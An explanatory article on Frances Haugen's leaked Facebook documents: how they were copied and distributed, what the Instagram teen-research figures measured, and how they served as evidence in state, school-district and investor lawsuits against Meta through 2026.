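# Frances Haugen's Facebook documents as evidence in lawsuits and in public archives

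## What Haugen copied, who received it and what it records

The Haugen documents are internal Facebook records that Frances Haugen, a product manager there, copied and disclosed in 2021. Journalists also call them the Facebook Papers. They include user research, presentations, plans for product changes and conversations among staff, and many concern harms that employees had linked to Facebook or to Instagram, which the company owns. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021. Lawyers for states, school districts, families and investors have since cited the documents against the company, and the technology site Gizmodo and Harvard University have put redacted copies online. Their strength as evidence depends on how Haugen chose them and on what the employees who wrote them had measured.

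### How Haugen copied the documents

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019, after jobs at Google, Pinterest and Yelp. *How Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen became the company's worst nightmare* (Morris, 2021) describes her post on a 200-person team that guarded against election interference. Facebook dissolved that team, Civic Integrity, in late 2020. In a conversation published as *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022), Haugen recalled contacting Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter, that same day. She left the company in May 2021.

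While working remotely during the pandemic, Haugen opened documents on Workplace, Facebook's internal social network, and photographed her screen with a phone. Her lawyers said that downloads or screenshots would have been more likely to arouse suspicion, according to Business Report's *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook* (2021), a reprint of a Washington Post article. They also said that a large share of Facebook's employees could open most of the same documents. A document's presence on Workplace therefore does not prove that an executive read it.

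Haugen's last weeks at Facebook shaped the collection. She had moved to Puerto Rico, then learned that Facebook did not let staff live there, and had to choose between returning and resigning. Horwitz flew out, and for about three weeks she searched for documents well beyond the scope of her own job, including in Instagram's records. Horwitz told her he could not ask for particular documents, but in the 2022 conversation he agreed that he had been pushing her, and she credited his questions with showing her which issues mattered to the public. She told CBS that she wanted to take "enough that no one can question that this is real", in an interview covered in Axios' *Facebook whistleblower's moment* (2021).

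Facebook objected to how the documents were selected. Fortune (2021) quoted a company tweet from that October, which said that "a curated selection out of millions of documents" could not support fair conclusions. The objection weakens any argument based on the number of documents, because Haugen picked what seemed important to her and to a reporter. The number of alarming documents in the collection therefore cannot show how often staff raised alarms, or how often managers acted on them. The objection matters much less for a single record. A survey result is the same regardless of what other documents Facebook holds, although a later document might correct it.

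### Where the documents went

The fullest set went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices what listed companies tell investors. Haugen's lawyers filed at least eight complaints there. An SEC complaint of this kind is a tip that asks the agency to investigate; a complaint in court opens a lawsuit. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* summarises eight of them, covering:

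- the 2020 election and the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021
- removal of hate speech
- teenagers' mental health
- human trafficking
- the ranking of posts
- exemptions from the rules for prominent users
- ethnic violence abroad
- audience figures given to advertisers

Because the alleged offence is misleading investors, the lawyers contrasted internal records with public statements. In the complaint on teenagers, for example, they compared Instagram's research with testimony that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, gave Congress in March 2021. If SEC enforcement led to a penalty, Haugen could receive 10 to 30% of it under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that also protects her as a whistleblower.

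The outcome of the eight complaints is unclear, and they remain allegations by Haugen's lawyers. The SEC told CBS that it does not comment on whether an investigation exists. In its quarterly report for early 2026, Meta (2026) disclosed that it had faced government investigations and requests since September 2021 over a former employee's allegations and release of documents, without naming an agency or giving a result. In an April 2025 letter, Senator Chuck Grassley (2025) asked Meta for the basis and outcome of every SEC investigation since 2015. He returned to the request in a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026).

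Congress received a redacted version of the documents. Cameron and Wodinsky explain in *Yes, There Are More Facebook Papers. Yes, It's a Lot* that the SEC got unredacted copies, while Haugen's legal team blacked out the names of low-level employees before passing the files on. Morris adds that the team also removed users' names.

The Wall Street Journal had its material before any of this became public, and began its series, the Facebook Files, in September 2021. Horwitz said Haugen gave the paper permission to publish the documents in full, but the Journal did not want to. Haugen had also hoped to include news outlets that publish in other languages, and after she went public her press team warned that journalists left out of the project would turn against her. She then gave access to more news organisations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) counted 17 in an American group and described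 a separate European one. Both groups began publishing on October 25, 2021. The American group worked from the version redacted for Congress, so its reporters could not ask the junior employees who wrote a memo what they had meant.

John Tye, a lawyer for Haugen at the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid, said that the team had shared some of the SEC material with the attorneys general of California, Massachusetts, Vermont, Nebraska and Tennessee, according to GigaLaw's *Lawyers for Facebook Whistleblower Share Documents with State Officials*. The five offices therefore had internal Facebook records by late October 2021 without having to subpoena them.

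### What each kind of record can show

The documents are very different sorts of evidence. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists titles such as "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout", "Max Reshare Depth Experiment", "What Happens If We Delete Ranked Feed?" and "Proposal to reset White House Instagram over hostile followers".

Experiments on ranking systems, the software that decides what each user sees, come closest to proving cause. When staff changed the feed for some users and compared them with others, the difference can show what the change did. In a simpler test, Facebook staff set up new accounts that followed verified conservative pages, including those of Fox News and Donald Trump, and recorded what Facebook recommended. Polarising recommendations appeared within a day and conspiracy pages within two, according to the study, which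 Haugen's lawyers quoted to the SEC. This is good evidence of how the recommendation system treated those accounts, but it doesn't show how many real users had the same experience.

One internal Facebook study estimated that the company acted on about 2% of hate speech, and another document estimated that it deleted less than 5%. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, replied that the "prevalence" of hate speech was 0.05%. Both sides could be right, because the internal figures measure how much hate speech Facebook caught, while Rosen's measures how much of what people viewed was hate speech.

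Surveys record what users report about themselves, and focus groups record how a few users talk about it. Slide decks summarize these findings for colleagues, often in headlines that leave out the conditions. Launch notes document what the company did, but proposals show only what someone suggested.

Staff discussion threads are the most quotable records and the hardest to weigh. After the Capitol riot, one employee wrote, "We've been fueling this fire for a long time", in a post quoted in Michigan Public's *The Facebook Papers*. The post shows that an employee held this view and shared it with colleagues, but not that the employee was right or that the company agreed.

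### The Instagram research

The most cited records are two slide decks from autumn 2019. Facebook published both decks, with a comment beside each slide, on September 29, 2021, the day before its head of safety testified to a Senate subcommittee. It did so only after the Journal warned that it would publish the slides itself, according to Input's *Facebook publishes heavily annotated research on Instagram's toxicity*. The release confirmed that both decks were genuine.

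The first deck, on "hard life moments", contains the line "We make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls." It reports a survey of Instagram users aged from 13 to over 65 in six countries. The survey had 22,410 respondents, according to the website Digital Wellbeing. According to the comments in Facebook's annotated copy, researchers first asked each person six yes-or-no questions, drawn at random from a longer list, about whether they had had a certain experience in the past 30 days. These questions covered life in general and did not mention Instagram. The researchers then asked anyone who answered yes at least once about one of those experiences, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse. The five possible answers ranged from "a lot better" to "a lot worse", with "no impact" in the middle.

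Fewer than 150 teenage girls across all six countries answered the follow-up question on body image. *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), a rebuttal by Facebook's head of research, reports that 22% of them answered "better" and 45.5% "no impact". That leaves 32.5%, or fewer than 50 girls, for "worse", which is the headline's one in three. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 150 would give this figure a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

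The 13% figure on suicidal thoughts is harder to trace to its source, because two different surveys produced a 13%. Haugen's lawyers wrote in the SEC complaint that 13.5% of teen girls on Instagram say it makes thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse, which matches the first deck. Raychoudhury reports that 38% of girls who struggled with such thoughts said Instagram made them better and 49% saw no impact, which leaves 13%.

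The other 13% comes from the second deck, the "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive", a study of teenagers in the United States and Britain. *Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health* (Fitton, Read and Thompson, 2022) cites a survey sample of 1,221 Americans and 1,282 Britons from the slides. Raychoudhury gives raw counts of 1,296 and 1,309. Researchers asked, "In the past month, have you felt or experienced any of the following?" and offered a list that included "Feeling like you wanted to kill yourself". They then asked whether any of the feelings had started on Instagram. The slide gave 13% for Britain and 6% for the United States.

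| Figure | Question | Whom the percentage covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3, body image | Did Instagram make it better or worse? | Teen girls in six countries who reported a body image problem in the past 30 days |
| 13.5%, suicide and self-injury | Did Instagram make it better or worse? | Teen girls in six countries who reported such thoughts in the past 30 days |
| 13% (Britain) and 6% (US), suicidal thoughts | Did the feeling start on Instagram? | Teens of both sexes who reported such thoughts and traced at least one problem to Instagram |

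News reports have confused these figures. Michigan Public, for instance, attributes the 13.5% to British girls. Meta's best-known correction, that the true figure is about 1%, applies only to the last row. According to comments in Facebook's annotated copy of the second deck, the slide left out teenagers who had problems but traced none of them to Instagram, and this omission alone roughly doubled the percentages. Of the roughly 2,600 people surveyed, 16 said they had suicidal thoughts that began on Instagram, which is closer to 0.6% than 1%.

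### How far Meta's objection holds

Meta's central objection is that the one-in-three figure covers only girls who already reported a body image problem. Meta is right about the denominator, and the share of all teenage girls must be smaller. If half of them had such a problem, for example, one in three of that half would be one in six overall. The slide's headline omits this condition, as does the SEC complaint, which refers to "13.5% of teen girls". The objection applies less to the Journal. Raychoudhury charged that its reporting had not made the distinction explicit, but the sentence quoted from the Journal describes the slide as summarising research about "teen girls who experience the issues".

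The correction doesn't change the finding that, among girls with a body image problem, more said Instagram made it worse than better. Body image was the only one of the 12 issues on the slide where this was true. A company deciding which users to protect would want to know about that group.

Facebook's second objection, that the research measured perceptions and could not show cause, is also valid. Respondents judged Instagram's effect on themselves, and the researchers had no comparison group of teenagers who did not use it. But the same weakness undermines Facebook's preferred counter-statistic. Raychoudhury argued that Instagram "helps many teens who are struggling" because more girls answered "better" than "worse" on 11 of the 12 issues. Those answers came from the same survey, so they also relied on small groups and self-reports.

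The second deck also drew on focus groups, whose method was weaker still. Researchers met 40 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in London and Los Angeles, recruited because they had struggled with problems such as low mood or body image. One slide stated that teens blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, and that this reaction was "unprompted". That is hard to accept at face value, because a question in the discussion guide, reproduced in Facebook's comments, asked participants to describe the "negative role" of social media for a person who is struggling with mental health. Fitton and colleagues, who had no stake in the dispute, found that the slides omitted the procedures of all three studies (the survey, the focus groups and a set of follow-up calls). They judged the results clearly limited but still useful for identifying problems to investigate.

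Meta has also complained more broadly that critics took the documents out of context and "conferred egregiously false motives" on its leaders and employees, according to Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation. In comments written in 2021 to give context for the Instagram decks, Meta called some of the researchers' headlines "myopic" and said that staff usually presented such decks live and discussed their limits. That may be true, and people who attended could testify to it, but the headlines still record what Instagram's researchers chose to tell their colleagues in 2019.

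### The estimate on friend recommendations

A staff thread about "People You May Know", the feature that suggests new friends, bears more directly on what Facebook knew. A Facebook researcher estimated in the thread that 70% of reported "adult/minor exploitation" on the platform traced back to the feature's recommendations, and another employee suggested switching it off for children. Context found that a lawsuit by a mother whose teenage daughter had been groomed by older users cited the thread. Meta has since stopped recommending children's accounts to adults.

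Context does not explain how the researcher reached 70%. The figure covers only reported cases, and it estimates what share of them began with a recommendation, not what share of recommendations led to abuse. A similar figure, 75% of inappropriate contact between adults and minors, surfaced separately in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, according to beSpacific's *Facebook and Instagram's algorithms facilitated child sexual harassment*, and it too was one employee's estimate. For a lawyer trying to show that Meta had warning of the danger, the exact percentage matters less than the fact that employees had identified the feature and a remedy in writing.

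## How states and school districts used the documents in their complaints

A lawyer who wants to prove that Meta ignored a warning must first write a complaint, usually without access to Meta's files. In federal court, the complaint must state facts that, if true, would make the claim plausible, a standard the Supreme Court set in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). If it doesn't, the judge dismisses the case, and the plaintiff may never reach discovery, when Meta would have to hand over its records. Anyone who alleges fraud must also describe the false statement in detail.

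These rules make it hard to bring claims that depend on what a company knew. A parent can describe a daughter's illness and a school district can count the counsellors it has hired, but neither can describe what Instagram's researchers told their managers. A claim that Meta failed to warn users requires facts suggesting that it knew, or should have known, of the danger. A claim that Meta deceived the public is much stronger if its own staff had written the opposite of what it said publicly. The Haugen documents allowed plaintiffs to quote a particular slide and give its date.

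State attorneys general can demand a company's records before they sue, so they needed Haugen's documents less than families, school districts and investors, who generally don't have that power.

### The families and the Seattle schools

Families were the first to sue, and hundreds of them had cases against social media companies by January 2023, according to NPR's *Seattle's schools are suing tech giants for harming young people's mental health* (2023). Dozens of the child-safety suits drew heavily on the Haugen documents. Context found the Instagram research slides cited in the cases of a 13-year-old girl from Colorado who had struggled with suicidal thoughts and an 18-year-old from Alabama. The Colorado family's lawyers cited the documents to support their claim that Meta knew its products were seriously hurting people, especially young users. They argued that the company should therefore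 have warned parents or changed the design.

Lawyers also cited staff discussions of safety features, such as warnings about excessive screen time and filters for unwanted content. They argued that Meta had considered these features but failed to act promptly. Meta replied that it had launched some protections before the leak, including anti-bullying tools on Instagram. That reply addresses a charge that Meta did nothing for children, but it doesn't explain why a particular proposal stalled.

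Seattle's school district sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube in January 2023. Its lawyers at the firm Keller Rohrback wrote that students' addiction to the platforms "directly affects Seattle public schools' ability to fulfill its educational mission". Popular Science's *Seattle schools sue social media companies over students' worsening mental health* describes this claim as the first of its kind. The district did not seek damages for any one child's illness.

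The district relied on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the whole community, traditionally by blocking a road or polluting a river, for example. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that many courts follow, an interference may be unreasonable if the defendant knows, or has reason to know, that it has a significant and lasting effect on the public. The Haugen documents were useful to Seattle on this point.

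The Seattle district described harm to its students' mental health and to its own finances. Its lawyers cited a 30% average increase between 2009 and 2019 in students who had felt so sad or hopeless for two weeks or more that they stopped some of their usual activities. Education Week (2023) reported that districts had diverted money from academics to hire mental health professionals and staff trained to work with children in crisis. Seattle asked for damages, an order to stop the nuisance, and money for prevention and treatment.

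Like the families, Seattle's school district cited the leaked Instagram research. The slides help show that Meta's staff had reported a problem. They contain no findings about Seattle's students or the district's budget, so the district had to rely on its own records for those. They also don't show what TikTok, Snap or Google knew. The complaint broadly accused all the companies of designing their platforms to "exploit the psychology and neurophysiology of their users", but Meta was the only one with thousands of internal pages leaked by a whistleblower. Google told Education Week that it had "invested heavily in creating safe experiences for children".

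Internal records were also useful to the Seattle district because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally protects online companies from liability for what their users post. The district's lawyers wrote that they were suing over the companies' own conduct, including recommending harmful material to young people. A Facebook document about how the company ranks or recommends posts fits that argument better than a collection of disturbing posts would, because it describes choices that Facebook's staff made.

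Even so, Johnson (2023) reported in *Seattle public schools' lawsuit against media giants like TikTok, Instagram and Facebook* that the suit's legal prospects were uncertain. Courts had disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applied. In November 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover making and selling a lawful product. But in December 2022 the vaping company Juul agreed to settle thousands of cases, many of them brought by school districts. Reason's *Seattle School District Sues Google, Facebook, Snapchat, and TikTok* (2023) was sceptical that Seattle's arguments would survive. Other districts still joined the litigation, and by October 2023 Seattle was one of 13 Washington State districts taking part.

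### The investors' suit

Investors needed leaked records even more. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires them to identify each misleading statement, explain why it was misleading, and plead facts that support a "strong inference" that the speaker knew this or was reckless. The law also normally halts discovery while the judge considers a motion to dismiss. Before seeing any company document that is not already public, an investor therefore has to plead what executives knew.

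Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, sued in October 2021 on behalf of the state's public employees' pension fund, within weeks of the first Facebook Files article. The complaint drew largely on Haugen's information, according to MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Securities Fraud Suit Over Statements About Content, Teen Safety*. The investors compared that information with Meta's public statements from April 27 to October 21, 2021. One group of statements concerned "cross-check", a program that gave prominent users special treatment. *Ohio Public Employees Retirement System v. Meta* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) records that Meta had said it applied its content rules consistently. The other group concerned teenagers. According to Courthouse News, the investors challenged these statements with research that described Instagram's negative effects as "common"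 and "severe", and with a finding that 14% of American boys said the app made them feel worse about themselves. They also used the one-in-three figure, which covers only girls who already had a body image problem, a condition that Courthouse News omits.

That missing condition matters less here than in a case about injury. The investors have to show that Meta's assurances misled the market, given what its executives had been told, and that shareholders lost money when the truth came out. They can do so without proving that Instagram harmed a third of all girls. Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation* dates the first disclosure to September 13, 2021, when the Journal began its series. The Facebook Files therefore serve both as a source for what Meta knew and as the event that allegedly brought down the share price.

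On September 30, 2024, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the claims about some statements and let others proceed, according to A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of California Pares Claims In Putative Class Action* (2024). At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not confirm them. In December 2025 the investors asked the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone who bought the shares in the relevant period. They contend that the disclosures reduced Meta's stock value by more than 14%, according to MLex's *Shareholders push to certify class in Meta securities case* (2025).

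### The states' investigation and their suits

The states began a joint investigation of Meta in November 2021. They were worried about Instagram before the leak. In May of that year, 44 attorneys general had asked Mark Zuckerberg to abandon a planned version for children under 13. The leak gave them documents to ask about. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General later noted that the investigation started around the time a whistleblower revealed Meta's internal research, but did not say that the disclosure led to the investigation.

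On October 24, 2023, after almost two years, 33 states filed a joint complaint in federal court in Northern California. Florida filed its own federal case, and seven more states and the District of Columbia sued in their own courts, bringing the total to 42 attorneys general. Of the five offices that had received Haugen's SEC material in 2021, California and Nebraska joined the joint federal complaint, while Massachusetts, Tennessee and Vermont sued in their own courts.

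Wilson Sonsini's *Coalition of States Sues Meta for Alleged Harms to Children and Teens* (2023) outlines the four-part "scheme" of which the 33 states accused Meta. The states allege that Meta built a business on young users' time and attention, then deployed features that encouraged compulsive use while assuring the public that the features were safe. They also allege that it published reports that made harm look rare while withholding internal data that showed otherwise, and that it kept the features despite its own research. Most of these allegations require evidence of what Meta knew, because the states sued under consumer protection laws that forbid unfair and deceptive practices.

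They also sued under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. For a service aimed at a general audience, that duty depends on whether the company has "actual knowledge" that the user is a child. A survey about body image is of little use for this claim. The states needed records of what Meta knew about underage accounts, and Meta held most of them.

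Massachusetts relied on its state consumer protection law and, like Seattle, on public nuisance. By suing in its own courts, it kept the case under state law and before a state judge.

### Where the allegations came from

The complaints draw on leaked pages, newspaper articles about those pages, and records that Meta handed over under legal demand. Readers can often tell which kind of source an allegation relies on, and the source affects how much weight the allegation deserves.

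Footnotes, where the lawyers supplied them, are the best guide to the source of a quoted document. Lawyers stamp each page of a large set of documents with a running number, known as a Bates number, and a prefix that identifies the set. In the master complaint that families' lawyers filed in the multidistrict litigation (MDL 3047) in February 2023, numbers beginning "Haugen_" mark leaked pages, and numbers beginning "META3047MDL" mark pages that Meta produced. A full citation lets another lawyer find the exact page and check whether the quotation is fair. The same slide deck can exist in both sets, so a "Haugen_" number shows which copy the lawyer used but does not rule out that Meta later produced the document too.

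A citation to the Wall Street Journal is weaker than one to the document itself, because it shows the reader only what a reporter selected, sometimes a single sentence. In the states' case, for example, Washington's attorney general announced that Meta's leaders had called young people a "valuable, but untapped" market. The Journal had printed almost the same words in September 2021, from an internal document that called "tweens", children of about 10 to 12, a valuable but untapped audience. The original is narrower than the announcement. It is arguably also worse for Meta, because most children of that age were too young to have an account.

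The third group, the material Meta itself turned over, supplied most of what was new. Washington's attorney general said that much of the federal complaint relied on confidential material not yet disclosed, and meanwhile pointed the public to information that former employees had released. California's attorney general likewise listed former employees' evidence and an internal document published by the Journal among the public sources. In the federal complaint, then, quotations left unredacted in October 2023 had probably appeared somewhere before, and redacted ones probably came from the states' investigation.

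### The redactions and the test for sealing

Wilson Sonsini described the federal complaint as "heavily redacted" when the states filed it. The states had blacked out passages because Meta claimed they were confidential. Under the Northern California court's local rules, a party that wants to file material another party has marked confidential submits it under a provisional seal, and the other party must then justify keeping it sealed. California's announcement therefore described the material as "conditionally under seal".

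The federal appeals court for the western states held in *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006) that the public has a strong presumptive right to see court records. Anyone who wants to seal a record tied to the merits of a case must give "compelling reasons", backed by specific facts, that outweigh this right. Trade secrets can qualify, but embarrassment, the risk of more lawsuits, or a company's own "confidential" stamp is not enough by itself. The same court said in *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler* (2016) that a lower standard, "good cause", covers filings only loosely related to the merits, such as many filings in discovery disputes. Judges in Northern California usually apply the stricter test to a complaint, because the whole case rests on it.

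Under that test, Meta's best grounds for secrecy were protecting business information that could help a competitor and the privacy of staff who had written candidly to colleagues. It could not have kept a document sealed merely because it made the company look bad. The states argued that the public should be able to read the evidence behind the charges. When New Hampshire released its own complaint, its attorney general, John Formella, said that residents "can now see that Meta's own documents acknowledge the harms".

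The two sides largely agreed on what to keep sealed in the complaint. The Arizona Attorney General's *Unredacted Complaint in Meta Lawsuit* (2024) includes a version with "limited redactions", dated November 22, 2023, and a court order on an "omnibus stipulation", a single agreement on all the sealing questions in the complaint. The names of certain non-executive employees stayed hidden, much as junior employees' names had in the copies of the Haugen documents for Congress. California released the new version on November 27, according to Tech Policy Press.

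The most damaging new passages concerned children under 13. The states alleged that Meta knew it had received many complaints about underage users on Instagram and had disabled only a fraction of the accounts. Associated Press' *Court document claims Meta knowingly designed its platforms to hook kids* (2023) put the complaints in the "millions", while the New York Times reported more than 1.1 million since early 2019. The states also quoted company documents in which Meta officials acknowledged designing products around weaknesses in young people's psychology, such as impulsiveness and susceptibility to peer pressure. Meta told the Associated Press that the complaint misrepresented its work.

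The state courts released their versions separately. Massachusetts's unredacted complaint came out in early November, and *New Hampshire's Unredacted Complaint Against Meta* (New Hampshire Attorney General, 2023) followed on December 1. New Hampshire alleges that Zuckerberg alone vetoed a ban on photo filters that imitate plastic surgery, although employees and outside experts agreed that the filters harmed users. The complaint quotes an internal description of the filters as "actively encouraging young girls into body dysmorphia", a disorder in which people fixate on imagined flaws in their appearance. It also quotes a former director of integrity as saying that Meta was "minimizing the harms that people are experiencing in the product". The filter allegation concerns a decision by the chief executive, whereas Haugen's slides mostly record researchers' findings.

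Some of these passages cannot have come from Haugen. New Hampshire alleges that Meta earned more than $540 million in advertising revenue in 2023 from users it linked to the state, well after Haugen had left the company.

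## What the documents can prove in court, and what happened in the cases of 2026

A lawyer can quote a leaked slide in a complaint without proving that it is genuine. At trial, the lawyer has to offer the document itself, and the judge decides whether jurors may see it. The Federal Rules of Evidence govern that decision in federal court. New Mexico's rules are similar, but California's differ in a way that affects internal company records.

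### From a leaked copy to a trial exhibit

A lawyer must first authenticate a document. Rule 901 requires enough evidence for a reasonable juror to conclude that the document is what the lawyer says it is. For example, Haugen could testify that she photographed a page on Workplace, or a former colleague could testify that they recognise it. This standard is easy to meet, and when Facebook published the two Instagram decks, it gave the plaintiffs enough evidence to authenticate them.

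The next obstacle is hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. But under Rule 801(d)(2)(D), a statement by an opposing party's employee does not count as hearsay if the employee made it while employed there, about a matter within the scope of the job. A slide deck on body image by Instagram's researchers easily meets this test, but a post about the Capitol riot by an engineer who worked on something unrelated might not. Meta cannot use the rule to introduce reassuring memos by its own staff, because the rule covers only statements offered against the employer.

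California's Evidence Code is stricter. It generally requires the company to have authorised the employee to speak for it on the subject, which is harder to show for a junior researcher.

A lawyer can avoid the hearsay problem by offering a memo only to show that managers received a warning. For that purpose it doesn't matter whether the warning was correct, but the lawyer has to show that it reached someone with the power to act.

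The document must also be relevant, meaning it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less likely. Even then, Rule 403 lets a judge exclude it if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. Evidence isn't unfair just because it hurts the defendant. In July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal multidistrict litigation, denied all five of Meta's motions to restrict the states' evidence. One would have excluded evidence that Meta had failed to warn users about overuse. She wrote that granting it would "effectively disembowel the case", according to MLex's *Meta loses bid to block evidence from trial against state AGs* (2026).

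Plaintiffs usually prefer Meta's own copy of a page, obtained in discovery, to Haugen's photograph of it. A company that produces a document from its own files can hardly deny that it is genuine, and the federal appeals court for the western states accepted this reasoning in *Maljack Productions v. GoodTimes Home Video* (1996). The produced file may also include the author, the date and comments that a photograph cuts off. A file from an executive's mailbox is also some evidence that the executive received it.

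Discovery can also give plaintiffs records that Haugen could not. Plaintiffs in these cases typically ask for records going back to the first development of a product or feature, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute (2025), and they can ask for records from after she left. The leaked copies still help plaintiffs decide what to request and check whether Meta has handed over everything it should.

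### Disputes over legal advice

Attorney-client privilege can keep a document out of evidence even if it is genuine and relevant. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers so that the company can get legal advice. It does not cover the underlying facts, so a survey result does not become privileged because a researcher emailed it to a lawyer. An unauthorised leak generally does not end the privilege. The privilege does not protect advice that a client sought in order to commit a crime or fraud.

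These disputes became more important because Meta's lawyers became more involved in research after the leak. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that, with rare exceptions, lawyers reviewed every report he published after Haugen's disclosures and edited the results. He said they also told him that some studies were too "risky" to conduct because of what Meta would learn. If this one former employee's account is accurate, the research Haugen copied is valuable partly because it predates this level of legal review, and later reports may show less of what researchers thought.

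In December 2025 a federal judge refused to let Meta stop a former researcher from disclosing information in a deposition (questioning under oath before trial). Meta considered the information privileged and called the researcher "disgruntled" (Eslinger, 2025, *Meta Can't Block 'Disgruntled' Researcher's Depo Responses*). The arguments continued into September 2026, when lawyers for injured users asked the court to appoint a special master, an outside official, to check Meta's privilege claims (Law360 case page, *In re: Social Media Adolescent Addiction*).

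### Haugen as a witness

Meta also tried to get evidence from Haugen herself. In July 2025 she asked the court to limit Meta's requests, many of which she called irrelevant and an attempt to smear her (Eslinger, 2025, *Facebook Whistleblower Calls Meta Discovery A Smear Job*). A federal judge doubted that evidence about Haugen would help Meta defend itself (Yuan, 2025, *US judge questions Meta whistleblower's relevance in social media addiction case*). There is good reason for that doubt, because Haugen's motives might matter if jurors had to take her word for something, but they have little bearing on a slide that Meta's own researchers wrote and Meta produced.

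In a brief filed that month, Meta (2025) argued that Haugen could not rely on the journalist's privilege, which can protect reporters from having to reveal sources and unpublished material. Meta's lawyers wrote that the privilege belongs to reporters, not their sources, and that writing a memoir had not made Haugen a journalist. They also argued that the First Amendment did not shield her communications with government officials.

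In August 2025, the magistrate judge threw out some of Meta's document requests, partly because of Haugen's First Amendment rights, but refused to restrict her deposition to particular topics, according to MLex's *Whistleblower Haugen staves off some Meta document requests* (2025). It is unclear whether the deposition took place. No known ruling admits or excludes a Haugen document by name, or decides whether lawyers may call her a "whistleblower" in front of jurors. During the 2026 Los Angeles trial, Haugen discussed the case on the news programme Democracy Now! as a commentator.

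### The "1 in 3 teen girls" slide as evidence

The slide with the one-in-three headline is authentic, and Instagram's researchers wrote it as part of their jobs, so under these rules a federal court could admit the headline against Meta. The girls' survey answers are a second layer of hearsay, because the girls did not work for Meta. A lawyer needs another exception, or an expert who can properly rely on the survey, to prove that the answers were true, but not to prove what the researchers reported.

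The slide is strongest as evidence of notice, because it gave Meta a reason to investigate, and perhaps to warn users, by autumn 2019. But a plaintiff whose illness began in 2017 cannot use it to show that Meta ignored a known danger at that time.

The slide can also help prove deception if a lawyer pairs it with a specific public statement. It would directly contradict an assurance that Meta had seen no sign of harm to girls' body image, but not a general promise to care about young people. In a June 2026 order in *In re: Social Media Adolescent Addiction*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that neither side had identified the statements at issue, declined to rule on them, and required the states to list them before trial.

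The slide cannot show that Instagram caused a particular child's illness, because it records only what a small group of girls believed about their own experience. To prove that, a family needs medical records, testimony about the child's life, and experts who can rule out other explanations. A school district needs both its budgets and evidence that the platforms caused the extra spending.

Meta could argue that the slide is unfairly prejudicial because the headline leaves out the survey's conditions, a complaint it has made before. That probably would not keep the slide out of evidence. The judge could instead let Meta show jurors those conditions, or tell them to treat the slide only as evidence of what Meta knew.

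### The evidence from Meta's own files

By late 2025 the plaintiffs had much more evidence than Haugen's collection. Six school districts, including Breathitt County in Kentucky and Tucson in Arizona, filed a joint brief in *In re: Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2025) that November. They alleged that Meta had clamped down on research showing that compulsive use harmed young users' mental health, according to Law360. Politico's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms to drugs* describes a 5,807-page filing from the same month, which included reports by four experts who studied the companies' internal records. In one exchange, a senior researcher at Meta wrote "IG is a drug", and a colleague replied, "We're basically pushers." These remarks suggest that some staff worried about compulsive use, but they are casual (one begins with "LOL") and are not a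 medical finding.

The districts' brief also described Project Mercury, a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it ended the project because the method was flawed. Because the study was an experiment, it is better evidence of cause than the Instagram surveys, but it cannot show what happened to a particular child.

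The states had a witness, Arturo Béjar, who had worked at Meta and could explain its records. He led engineering for a Facebook user-protection team until 2015 and returned as a consultant on Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021. Meta tried to keep him from testifying because he had deleted messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Gonzalez Rogers let him testify but said the deletions could lead to an "adverse inference" instruction, according to the Daily Journal's *Whistleblower can testify at social media addiction trial despite deleted Signal messages*. Such an instruction allows jurors to assume that missing evidence was unfavourable.

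In August 2026 Béjar testified that Meta's internal studies had found young users exposed to harmful experiences at much higher rates than the company publicly acknowledged, as Ruwitch reported in *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). This testimony is directly relevant to deception because he compared Meta's public claims with its internal measurements. His broader view that Meta put profit ahead of safety is a judgement about motive, which Meta's lawyers could challenge in cross-examination.

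More material became public in October 2026, after the states had settled. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta had set an internal goal to get academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to worsening mental health. The newly unredacted documents also showed that Meta had rejected its own staff's proposals to study the effects on teenagers' health. The campaign against Haidt does not show that he was right. The rejected proposals matter more in court because they help counter Meta's argument that it researched these problems in good faith.

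### The Los Angeles and New Mexico child-safety verdicts

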